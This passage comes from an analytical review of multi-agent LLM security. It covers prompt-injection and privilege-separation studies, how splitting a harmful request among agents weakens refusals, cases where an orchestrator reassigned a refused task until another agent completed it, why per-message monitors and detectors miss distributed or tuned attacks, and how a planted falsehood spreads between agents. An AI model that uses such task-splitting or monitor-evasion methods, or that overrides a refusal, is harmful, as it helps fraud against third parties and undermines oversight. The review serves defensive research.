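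Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested this directly in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, using attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the challenge, 649 also worked against a single OpenClaw agent running on gpt-5-mini. They then split the job between two agents. One read the emails and could only store a summary, while the other could send email but saw only the summary.

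| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent | 649 |
| One agent, with email content put into a fixed format | 92 |
| Two agents with separate tools | 2 |
| Two agents and the fixed format | 0 |

The first row is 649 because Cheng and Tsao chose the attacks that had beaten the single agent. Some would probably fail against it on a second try, which makes every alternative look better than it is. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 22,899 attacks had been equally likely to work, rerunning the 649 on the single agent should have produced about 18 successes rather than 2.

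The selection is a more serious problem when asking whether teams are riskier. Cheng and Tsao never tried the other 22,250 attacks on the two agents, so their experiment could not have found an attack that fails against one agent but works against two. They also didn't try attacks designed to survive a summary, such as control-flow hijacking. The two researchers work at Trend Micro, a security company.

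The conflict with Triedman and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Whether dividing work among agents helps depends on how much of the attack survives each handoff. In an invented example, a single agent obeys the hostile hotel page in 5% of runs. In the team, the web reader mentions the verification desk in 80% of its summaries, the orchestrator turns half of those mentions into tasks, and the email agent carries out 90% of those tasks. The attack then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 36%, of runs, more often than against the single agent, because the request looks more legitimate by the time it reaches the email tool. If the orchestrator passes on only one mention in twenty, the rate falls to 3.6% and the team is slightly safer than the single agent.

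Cheng and Tsao's data fit the safer case, although the attack failed at a different point. With two agents and the fixed format, planted content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries, but the second agent never acted on it. That protection depended partly on a model's judgement, and the only guarantee was that the first agent could not send email, whatever it read.

### When separate permissions limit the damage

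In the travel assistant, the web reader has no email tool, but its report can still lead another agent to send an email. A list of each agent's tools therefore understates what an attacker can do through that agent. If the other agents carry out every request they receive from within the team, the web reader can indirectly use all of the team's tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it and delegates the task.

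Checking the user's permissions doesn't necessarily stop an attacker's instructions, because the check covers who is using the system rather than who wrote the instructions. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), an orchestrator works with a database agent that can see private data only if the user has the right to see it. An attacker without that right plants instructions in public data. When a privileged employee asks a question that leads the agent to this data, the agent can follow the planted instructions with the employee's access, even though the access rule works as designed.

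Dividing work among agents limits damage much more reliably when ordinary software outside the model enforces the limits. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can only propose an upload, an email or a new delegation, and a separate monitor decides whether the user's permissions cover it. The monitor also controls whether the agent may widen its own permissions or pass them on. If the customer's request authorises one email to one colleague, such a monitor can block the message to the verification desk even though all the agents treat it as necessary.

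Another option is to restrict what agents can tell each other. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) tested a shopping agent in which the part that read untrusted reviews could pass on only simple data, such as a whole number. Because a number can't contain an instruction, the attacks stopped working, and the agent remained about as useful. This approach would suit an agent that reads web pages only to report a price, but not one that has to explain a hotel's cancellation policy.

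Protecting each agent separately also stops some attacks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt the *OMNI-LEAK* system with CaMeL in every agent, the attack failed in all five trials because it relied on getting the database agent itself to make an extra query. Boundary laundering gets around this protection by moving the planted text to a different agent. Their remedy is to keep instructions and untrusted data in separate channels throughout the team.

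These limits don't catch an attack that stays within what the user allowed. The customer authorised a hotel booking in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. If a dishonest page makes a bad hotel at 149 euros sound like the best choice, the booking agent can pay for it with the customer's card. A monitor that checks only the city, the price and the payment will approve the booking.

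## Why harm is harder to see when a task is divided

In most of the attacks described so far, an outsider planted text for agents to read. The attacker can also be the person giving the orders. Suppose a customer of the travel assistant wants to pose as a hotel and write to its other guests to collect their card details. A single agent that reads this request will probably refuse. If an orchestrator splits the request so that one agent looks up an address, another lays out a letter and a third sends an email, each job looks like ordinary office work.

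### What one part reveals

A short calculation shows how much evidence of harm an agent can miss when it sees only one part of a task. Suppose that among requests of this kind, there is one fraudulent request for every 1,000 honest ones, so the prior odds of harm are 1 to 1,000. The fraudulent request has four parts: looking up guests' contact details, copying the hotel's letterhead, asking for payment details and linking to an outside website. Each part also appears in some honest requests, but assume that each is ten times as common in fraudulent ones.

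Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then multiplies the odds by ten for each part an agent sees. This assumes that the parts are independent among honest requests and among fraudulent ones, so that within each group the presence of one part doesn't make another more likely.

| Parts seen | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
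| One | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Two | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| Three | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Four | 10 to 1 | 91% |

An agent that sees only the letterhead job is right to do it. If it refused every request with a 1% chance of being fraudulent, it would turn away about 100 honest requests for every fraudulent one. An agent that sees all four parts should refuse. So the fraud can succeed when four agents each get one part, even if they all act sensibly and their safety training is as good as the single agent's.

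The independence assumption often overstates the loss. If honest and fraudulent letters that ask for payment details both nearly always contain a link, the link adds almost no evidence, and an agent that sees everything reaches a probability of about 50% instead of 91%. The loss almost disappears if one part of the task is enough to reveal the fraud. For instance, an agent that writes the fraudulent letter has much better evidence than one that only clicks "send".

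The calculation also applies only to agents that see only part of the task. In a star arrangement, the orchestrator reads the customer's whole request before splitting it, so it has all the evidence and could refuse. A single agent can also see only one part at a time, if a customer asks for the four parts in four separate conversations. Whether a team does worse than one agent therefore depends on which agents see enough to recognise the harm and whether they act on it.

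### The same harmful tasks under 13 designs

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, using three existing collections of harmful tasks: 100 tasks in a web browser (such as phishing and defamation), 160 requests to write malicious software, and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. The attacker is a user who asks for something harmful. The researchers kept the tasks and scoring the same and changed only the design of the system.

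One study compared a single agent with 12 multi-agent designs that differ in the agents' roles, how the agents are connected and what each one can remember. In some designs, an orchestrator plans the task and one executor with all the tools carries it out. In others, the orchestrator directs two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. When four specialists use a browser, each can do only one thing: click, fill in forms, scroll or open pages.

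Each run ends in one of four outcomes:

- *planning refusal*, where the system refuses before doing anything;
- *execution refusal*, where an agent refuses after the work has been handed out;
- *harmful action*, where the system does something harmful but doesn't finish the task;
- *harmful task*, where it completes what the user asked for.

The table gives the share of tasks that reached the last outcome with GPT-4o, the study's main model. Agents in these designs kept their memories private.

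| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a general goal | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given a detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor, given one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
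| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Including the memory variants, the multi-agent system completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 27 of the 36 comparisons with GPT-4o, tied in two and completed fewer in seven. The worst design varied by type of task. In the browser, using a single executor halved the rate of harmful completions, while using two specialists nearly quadrupled it. For code, every multi-agent design had a higher rate than the single agent, and the chain had by far the highest. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of design, coding, review and testing resembles normal engineering, so a harmful request looks like a legitimate specification by the time later agents read it.

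The desktop results are too few to support firm conclusions, since the rise from 4.5% to 9.1% was from two tasks to four. GPT-4o also completed almost none of the harmless desktop tasks, which were generally harder, so the low rates of harm on the desktop may partly reflect low ability.

Small differences elsewhere are also uncertain because language models judged the outcomes and made mistakes. After a round of manual corrections, a spot-check of a tenth of the remaining records found discrepancies in 7% of those checked. The researchers corrected these, but the unchecked records presumably contain more. Such an error rate could easily account for the gap between 10% and 7% in the browser, though not the one between 10% and 38%.

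The paper also reports that the browser specialists were more capable than the single agent as well as more dangerous. They completed 95% to 98% of the 42 harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent, a difference of one or two tasks. In coding, the specialists completed fewer harmless tasks than the single agent (38% to 48%, compared with 58%). It is safer to conclude only that a test of ordinary performance in the browser would have shown no sign of the extra harm.

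### Is missing context the explanation?

Hagag and colleagues attribute much of the effect to missing context. In the designs with an orchestrator, each specialist starts fresh every time and receives only the orchestrator's latest instruction, so it never sees the user's request unless the orchestrator copies it in. In the browser mesh, by contrast, the agents could see the overall goal, and the system refused 78% of harmful tasks at the planning stage.

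But missing context can't be the main reason that 38% of the browser tasks ended in completed harm. The orchestrator saw the whole request, yet planning refusals fell from 75% with one agent to 40% with two specialists. If the orchestrator had also refused 75% of the tasks, at most 25% could have reached the specialists and ended in completed harm.

The rate of completed harm rose from 10% with one agent to 38% with two specialists, and the orchestrator's greater willingness to proceed contributed more to that rise than anything the specialists did. The share of tasks that got past planning rose from 25% to 60%, and the share of those that ended in completed harm rose from 40% to 63%. The first change alone would have raised the overall rate from 10% to 24%, while the second alone would have raised it to 16%.

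Two other results support this. The executor that received one action at a time also had a narrow job, yet harmful completions in that design were only 3%. When every specialist could see the full history of the run, including the other agents' reasoning, harmful completions with four browser specialists rose from 31% to 33%. Specialists refused during execution in 2% of tasks with or without the full history.

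A plausible explanation is that the role changes how the model treats the request. A model choosing which specialist should act next may treat the request as a scheduling problem, and a model told that it is a "click specialist" may not consider the purpose of the click, even when that purpose is visible. The paper describes a "responsibility gap" in which no agent assesses the whole task. None of the agents' prompts mentioned safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether telling agents to check the overall goal would close the gap.

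Missing context looks more important in coding, where a single part of a task reveals more. With two coding specialists, refusals during planning fell from 84% to 14%, but agents then refused another 36% of tasks during execution. An agent can often recognise malicious code when asked to write it, but an instruction to click a button usually shows no sign of harm.

The other memory results were mixed. The researchers tested stars and meshes on all three kinds of task, first with private memory, then with each agent also seeing its own past reasoning, and finally with a full shared history. As memory expanded, harmful completions fell steadily in the coding mesh, from 20.6% to 15%, but rose steadily in the coding star, from 17.5% to 23.8%, and in the desktop mesh, from 13.6% to 18.2% (only from six tasks to eight). The researchers counted the other three combinations as showing no effect.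 More context can help an agent recognise a harmful task, but it can also help the agent complete it.

### How much newer models change

In the browser tests of all six models, the effect of dividing a task depended heavily on the model. Harmful completions rose from 9% with one agent to 40% with two specialists for Qwen3-VL, an open model, and from 27% to 42% for Llama 70B. GPT-5-mini never exceeded 5% in the designs that varied roles, and Claude Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%. GPT-5.4, the most recent of the six, stayed at or below 3% in every browser design. On the coding tasks, its rate of harmful completions was 0% however the roles were divided and 1.2% in the chain.

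These low figures leave out tasks that the system began but didn't finish. As a single browser agent, GPT-5.4 took some harmful action in 3% of tasks and completed none. When an orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan, the system took harmful action in 28% of tasks and completed 3%. Planning refusals fell from 93% to 61%. Dividing the work therefore weakened this model's refusals in one design, although the rate of completed harm rose only slightly.

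On the desktop, GPT-5.4 completed five harmful tasks (11.4%) as a single agent, seven (15.9%) with an orchestrator and one executor, and three with four specialists. The desktop was the only setting where the newest model completed a noticeable number of harmful tasks, and the numbers are too small to show whether the design made a difference.

All of these results concern direct misuse, not planted instructions, poisoned memories or compromised agents. The requests were also written for single agents, so none were tailored to the way a particular team divides its work. A determined attacker would presumably tailor them, which might raise the rates for GPT-5.4.

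### A study that often found the opposite

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compares one GPT-4o agent with five existing multi-agent designs. Three have a central orchestrator, and two let agents hand work to each other. The systems were tested on four sets of tasks, which cover running harmful code (RedCode), misuse of websites (SafeArena), misuse of tools (AgentHarm), and malicious instructions added to a harmless request (Agent Security Bench, or ASB). The table shows how often each system completed the harmful task.

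| System | RedCode | ASB | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, central | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29% |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19% |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8% | 70.7% | – | – |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73% | 99% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

The study has no SafeArena result for OpenAI Agents, and the table omits its AgentHarm result because the published outcomes add up to 113%. In the remaining 18 comparisons, the multi-agent system completed more harmful tasks than the single agent in 7 and fewer in 11. On SafeArena, every multi-agent system tested completed fewer.

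A system can complete fewer harmful tasks because it refuses more often or because it tries and fails. On RedCode, the centralised LangGraph team acted on 88% of the harmful requests and the single agent on 72%, even though the team completed fewer of them (53% compared with 62.5%). The team tried and failed on another 35%, compared with 10% for the single agent. Four of the five teams acted on more harmful requests than the single agent did. Some of the teams' apparent safety came from failed attempts, which might succeed with a better model.

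Arora and colleagues also recorded which part of each system refused. They argue that very small instructions hide the harmful goal from the agents that carry them out, and cite Magentic-One's results on SafeArena as evidence. Its orchestrator gives the web agent single steps, such as opening a site or clicking a button, and in 66% of runs no agent refused or gave a warning. In LangGraph, where agents receive larger tasks, this happened in 30% of runs.

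This comparison only partly supports the argument, because the two systems also differ in how they plan and arrange the model's input. LangGraph's planner alone stopped 52% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 3% for Magentic-One's, so much of the difference arose before any web agent received an instruction. Small instructions may well hide harm, but the single agent, which saw everything, completed more of these harmful tasks than Magentic-One did.

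In a multi-agent system, one agent's refusal may not stop the others, a weakness that a single agent doesn't have. When Magentic-One's planner refused to write a plan, the system called the other agents anyway because it had no instruction to halt. On AgentHarm, those agents usually refused too, which accounts for most of the system's refusals. In a LangGraph run, one agent refused a harmful task, and the orchestrator gave it to another agent, which completed it. Such overruled refusals were rare in most of the tests. An operator could prevent them with an ordinary rule that any refusal ends the run, though it would also stop some legitimate work.

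Tests with a second model, the small open Qwen3-30B, showed that downstream agents can also compensate for a planner that misses harmful tasks. With Magentic-One on AgentHarm, Qwen's planner stopped no harmful tasks, but the other agents stopped 82% of them. On RedCode, the same team let 99% through without a refusal. AgentHarm's requests are openly harmful, so part of one can still look harmful, while a harmful computer command often resembles routine maintenance. This fits the point that the loss from dividing a task depends on what each part reveals.

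### When neither part looks harmful

In both of these studies, the whole request usually looks harmful. Arif and colleagues instead tested the composition effect described earlier, in which an attack works only when a harmless-looking phrase is combined with harmless-looking hidden text in one agent's instructions.

The attack counted as successful when the compromised agent printed the reserved marker, which rarely happened unless both the phrase and the hidden text were present. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded in 0% of runs with neither part, 5% with only the phrase, 3% with only the hidden text and 73% with both. With Llama-4-Scout, an open model, the corresponding rates were 0%, 4%, 3% and 69%.

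The separation was weaker with smaller models. In some tests, the hidden text alone produced the marker in 40% to 50% of runs, although the paper describes such false activations as near zero. In those cases, a defender who tested the compromised agent by itself would have had a fair chance of finding the hidden text.

The high rates also reflect conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers simulated the software that assigns each piece of the request to an agent, and the 73% rate came from a setting where the phrase made its piece much more likely to go to the compromised agent. Without that effect, GPT-5-mini's rate was 22%. Dividing a task can therefore protect a system by separating two pieces that a single agent would always receive together.

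### Refusing less is different from escaping notice

Most of the evidence so far concerns whether agents refuse harmful requests, whereas surveys that call multi-agent attacks "covert" are making a claim about whether a monitor or a person watching the system would notice the harm. An agent that complies may leave a complete record of what it did, and an operator who reads it can still stop the next attempt. Neither Hagag and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues measured how often a separate monitor would have caught the harm.

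The worked example suggests the likely result of such a test. A monitor that judges each of the four jobs separately estimates a 1% probability of harm each time and raises no alarm, while a monitor that reads all four together estimates 91%. The second monitor can still detect the harm after the task is divided, as long as the operator records all the messages and can tell which ones belong to the same request. Matching messages to a request can fail when a message loses the record of where it came from.

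Making the first monitor more sensitive would also make it flag more honest messages. Suppose each honest message has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others. In honest runs of 20 messages, the monitor would flag at least one message in about 18% of runs. To reduce that to 1% of runs, the operator would have to make the monitor wrongly flag only about one message in 2,000, and it would then miss more attacks. A single agent that takes 20 steps poses the same problem, so teams are harder to monitor in this way only if they produce more messages to check.

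Arif and colleagues tested detection with several small models built to flag unsafe prompts and outputs. They measured each detector's F1 score, which falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The larger detectors caught a fair share of the basic attacks. After the researchers tuned the attack, every detector's score fell sharply, and the smaller detectors' scores fell almost to zero.

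This result measures detection, but it doesn't show that a team is harder to monitor than one agent. The researchers didn't run the detectors on a single agent with the same two parts in its prompt, or test a monitor that could follow the request through the system. The detectors may also have had little to find, because a successful attack only had to print a marker. An attack that sent out customers' data might have been easier to spot.

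### What an audit of final answers misses

The best evidence on visibility concerns privacy. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent whose appointment confirmation leaked nothing, although its message to another agent had contained the patient's complete medical record. An auditor who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

To measure how common this is, the researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the system receives 29 sensitive facts and needs three of them to do the job. The researchers ran each scenario on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with a single agent and with a coordinator and a worker. They counted a leak whenever at least one unneeded fact appeared in the place they were checking. After they excluded a few failed runs, 4,979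 matched pairs of runs remained.

| Where the unneeded fact appeared | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The final outputs of the two-agent teams leaked less than those of the single agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that this may be because the teams' prompts were more structured, and they didn't test a single agent with similar prompts. But with every model, the messages between agents leaked far more than the final outputs. With GPT-4o, 17% of the team's final outputs and 77% of its internal messages contained unneeded information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least, at 3% and 28%.

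By the paper's own standard, audits of final outputs miss about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. The paper reports that they miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs in which the output was clean and an internal channel leaked.

The standard is strict, however. It counts as leaked any fact that one agent tells another without the task requiring it, even if no outsider ever sees it. The researchers call this over-sharing and say it isn't necessarily a breach, so a rate of 69% doesn't mean that 69% of runs exposed anyone's data to an outsider. Over-sharing can still break data-protection rules, and it gives an attacker who compromises the second agent more to steal.

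The comparison with a single agent is fair only for the final output. A single agent cannot leak data in messages between agents, and the rise from 43% to 69% comes entirely from places where only the team could leak. But a single agent can also leak data outside its final output, such as in its written reasoning or in what it sends to tools. El Yagoubi and colleagues cite a finding by Green and colleagues that single reasoning models often reveal private data in their reasoning while giving a clean answer. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' own smaller test, agents sent unneeded data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Checking only final answers therefore already misses some leaks from single agents, and dividing the task adds messages between agents, which such a check also misses.

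Attacks also had little effect on these leaks. In *AgentLeak*'s main experiment, internal messages leaked information in 69.3% of runs without an attack, 70.6% with weak attacks and 66.3% with strong ones. These figures don't support the paper's suggestion that attacks explain why its main rate for internal messages is about twice the rate in a smaller test without attacks. Agents shared too much because they passed on the full context of a task by default. *AgentLeak* is good evidence that agents' internal messages contain information that their final answer doesn't, but weak evidence that attackers exploit this.

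An operator who owns the whole system can read its internal traffic. In tests without attacks, a filter on final outputs cut the leak rate in those outputs from 48% to 1% but left the rate in internal channels at 31%. The researchers then also built a filter for internal messages and shared memory. Across 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the facts that the filter removed. Even a monitor that reads every message can miss information that agents conceal in ordinary-looking text. Hagag and colleagues note that this concealment can happen without anyone intending it.

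## When agents multiply factual errors and when they correct them

Agents can also mislead each other by accident. Suppose the travel assistant's web reader misreads a hotel's terms and reports that the customer can cancel free of charge. The booking agent, which hasn't seen the page, pays for the room on that basis, and the email agent repeats the mistake to the colleague. Surveys list such errors among the things that multi-agent systems amplify.

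Errors compound with the number of steps in a task, whether one agent or several carry them out. If a task takes five steps, each step has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result, the task fails in 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%, of runs. Dividing the steps among five agents changes that rate only if it changes the number of steps, the chance of an error at each step, or the chance that an error spoils the result.

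Handoffs between agents can raise the error rate. A single agent that misreads a hotel room's cancellation terms still has the web page in its context and may notice the mistake when it pays. If a web reader agent reads the page and a separate agent books the room, the booking agent has only the web reader's report. Agents also tend to drop expressions of doubt when they pass reports on. If the web reader writes that the room "appears to be refundable" and the orchestrator shortens this to "refundable", the booking agent has no reason to check the terms.

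But a second agent can check the previous agent's work. If checks catch half of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 2.5% and the task fails in 11.9% of runs. The table adds an invented 2% chance that each of the four handoffs loses something essential.

| Five steps, each with a 5% error rate | Share of runs that fail |
|---|---|
| One agent, or five agents with perfect handoffs and no checks | 22.6% |
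| Five agents with imperfect handoffs | 28.6% |
| Five agents with checks and perfect handoffs | 11.9% |
| Five agents with checks and imperfect handoffs | 18.7% |

With these numbers, the team with both checks and imperfect handoffs still beats the single agent. But a checker can also add an error by "correcting" a right result. In this example, checks that catch half of the errors do more harm than good if they also spoil more than about 2.6% of the correct results.

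Whether a checker can catch an error also depends on the kind of error. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *factuality error*, which contradicts the facts, from a *faithfulness error*, which contradicts or goes beyond the evidence the agent had. If a hotel's page wrongly lists free cancellation and the web reader repeats it, that is a factuality error, and rereading the page won't reveal it. If the page shows that cancellation isn't free but the web reader reports that it is, that is a faithfulness error, which any agent with access to the page could find.

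### Where the factor of 17 comes from

A much-quoted figure for accidental errors comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, mostly of three or four agents:

- *independent*, where the agents work separately and a final step merges their outputs;
- *centralised*, where an orchestrator hands out the work and reviews the results;
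- *decentralised*, where all the agents debate with each other for several rounds and then settle on an answer;
- *hybrid*, where an orchestrator is in charge but agents can also message each other directly.

The original December 2025 version tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, on four sets of tasks. An April 2026 revision added two more sets. The single agent and the teams had the same prompts, tools and total budget of tokens (the units of text that models process), which makes this a much better comparison than most in this field.

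The headline result was that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with centralised coordination. VentureBeat reported that errors in independent systems "were amplified by 17.2 times compared to the single-agent baseline", and InfoQ (2026) wrote that independent agents can amplify errors "up to ~17×" when mistakes propagate unchecked. Readers are likely to take this to mean that a team of independent agents gets things wrong 17 times as often as one agent.

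The original version of the paper defined the factor as the team's error rate divided by the single agent's and called it a "relative failure probability", but its own success rates rule that definition out. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, so no team could have failed even twice as often. The independent teams failed on 63%, 1.18 times as often, and the other three designs' failure rates were within 3% of the single agent's.

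The revision separates two measures. The *task-level* measure is the ratio of failure rates, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3, though the averages above imply slightly lower ratios. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are *trace-level* estimates, which Kim and colleagues derived by analysing the tokens in the records of what the agents wrote and did during each run. A record can contain the same mistake many times, and some mistakes in it may never affect the answer, so a trace-level factor doesn't measure how much more often a team fails.

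Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post about the study, gives another definition: "the rate at which a mistake by one agent propagates to the final result". That rate can't exceed 1, so it can't be 17.2 either.

The study also measured factual errors, using separate checks for each kind of task, and found almost the opposite pattern. The three designs in which agents communicate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent on average, while the independent teams made 4.6% more. The centralised team therefore made fewer factual errors than the single agent, despite its amplification factor of 4.4 on the other measure.

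Even if the factor of 17.2 is accurate, it is poor evidence that agents spread errors to one another, because the independent agents never exchange messages. Their mistakes reach the final answer because nothing checks them before the merge. On the trace-level measure, every team that communicates has a lower factor than the independent agents.

The original version also reported that amplified errors did more damage on tasks with many tools, but this effect was no longer statistically significant with the two extra sets of tasks. The analysis was unlikely to settle the question in any case, because it used the same amplification factor for a design across all sets of tasks. A regression on such a factor can't easily separate error amplification from other differences between the designs.

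### How much accuracy the teams gained or lost

The success rates are more informative than the amplification factors. The table shows the average share of tasks completed. A few of its figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
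| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Programming (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% | – |

The last two rows rest on only 20 tasks each, so small differences there mean little. But the gap between finance and crafting is far too large to be noise. Every kind of team did much better than the single agent in finance, including the independent one that supposedly multiplies errors 17-fold, and much worse in crafting.

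Kim and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, and a mistake about revenue doesn't affect the work on costs. In crafting, each action changes what is left in the inventory, so every later step depends on the earlier ones. An agent that takes over halfway must know exactly what has happened so far.

Some of the loss in crafting may have little to do with errors passing between agents. The total budget was fixed, so each agent in a team had less to spend on reasoning than the single agent did, and messages used up part of its share. Kim and colleagues think this left too little to keep track of the inventory. A team with a larger budget might lose less, but it would cost the operator more.

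The study also sorted errors by type. Omissions, where agents overlooked facts they had already established, were least common in centralised teams, even though each agent saw only part of the work. The rate was 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 24.1% for independent teams. The orchestrator apparently noticed gaps when it combined the results. Contradictions were also rarer when teams had an orchestrator or the agents debated.

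Hybrid teams did worse on other kinds of error. Numerical mistakes, such as rounding errors that build up over several calculations, rose to 26.4%, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% for single agents. Another 12.4% were coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or confusion over who was doing what, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. A lone agent cannot have these failures. Adding direct messages between agents to a team that already had an orchestrator therefore seems to have created more problems than it solved.

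### What happens to a planted falsehood

The study by Kim and colleagues shows how often teams fail when nobody interferes, but it doesn't follow individual errors from agent to agent. To do that, researchers usually plant the error themselves. A planted error is easy to recognise, but the experiment starts after the mistake has happened, so the results can't show how often teams make mistakes of their own.

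Xie and colleagues planted a single false statement and tracked which agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the statement if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if the output mentioned it only to reject it. For example, if the statement is that a program needs version 2 of some library, an agent that writes code for version 2 has adopted it even if the agent never names the version. Xie and colleagues say a team has reached a *false consensus* when the average share of agents that hold the statement stays above a set threshold for several rounds.

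Their model is a more detailed version of the epidemic equation described earlier. In each round, an agent that holds the false statement drops it with probability *d*. An agent that doesn't hold it has probability *p* of picking it up from each colleague that holds it and whose output the agent reads. With *k* such colleagues, the chance of picking it up is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table shows the values that best fit the experiments.

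| Structure | *p* | *d* | Share of agents holding the statement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The most worrying column is *d*, the combined rate of forgetting, self-correction and outside verification. It never exceeds 2.5% per round, so agents that had accepted the false statement almost never gave it up. Hu and colleagues argued that agents reinforce each other's false statements, and this result provides some of the evidence they lacked, at least for statements that an experimenter chose.

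The mesh has by far the lowest *p*, perhaps because an agent that hears from many colleagues gives each one less weight. But its larger number of connections makes up for this. In a mesh of five agents, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting the statement if one colleague holds it and an 84% chance if all four do. The first agent to hold it would convert 0.37 × 4, or about 1.5, others on average in the first round. The statement would therefore spread at first even if every agent dropped it after one round.

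Xie and colleagues generalise this into an early warning rule. A false statement tends to grow if *p*, multiplied by a measure of how densely the agents are connected (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links), is greater than *d*. The rule doesn't suit some teams, such as a chain where messages travel only one way. The measure is then zero, so the rule predicts no growth, but an error by the first agent can still reach the last.

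An attacker can exploit this by planting one false statement in a well-connected agent. Unlike a prompt injection, the statement needs no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. Xie and colleagues built a defensive layer between the agents that records which claims derive from which and intervenes when a doubtful claim spreads. It kept the false statement from taking hold at the end of at least 89% of runs, without changing who could message whom.

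The share of agents that hold a false statement has no real equivalent for a single agent. A fair comparison would put the same statement in a single agent's context and measure how often its final answer relied on the statement. If it nearly always did, the team would have inherited the error rather than amplified it, however many agents repeated it.

An older study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), measured damage to the final result instead. It used two methods to insert mistakes into agents' responses and tested six systems on four kinds of task. Performance dropped least, by 5.5%, in a hierarchy where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other. The other structures were a one-way chain and a line of agents that could reply to their neighbours. Performance dropped by 10.5% in the better of these and by 23.7% in the worse.

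This seems to conflict with the results of Xie and colleagues, where every agent in the structure with a central agent ended up holding the false statement, but the two studies measure different things, and where the error starts may also matter. If one of the directed agents makes a mistake, the other can point it out and the agent in charge can reject it. If the central agent accepts the false statement, it passes it to all the other agents, which in a pure star cannot check it with each other.

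The 2024 study also tried two remedies: letting every agent challenge the others' outputs, and adding an inspector that reviews and corrects messages. In the best case, these corrected 96.4% of the faulty agents' errors, though an agent that makes frequent, deliberate mistakes is probably easier to catch than one whose mistakes are occasional and plausible. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that interaction only makes errors worse, because a lone faulty agent has no other agent to correct it.

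### When debate helps

The best-known way for agents to correct each other is *debate*. Several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds, before they vote or agree on a final answer. In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate improved the factual accuracy and reasoning of language models, but Smit and colleagues found that it didn't reliably beat *self-consistency*, where one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer becomes the final one.

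Self-consistency is the right comparison for debate because it allows several attempts without discussion, like the ten unconnected agents in the earlier example. If debate only matches self-consistency, the discussion has not improved the results.

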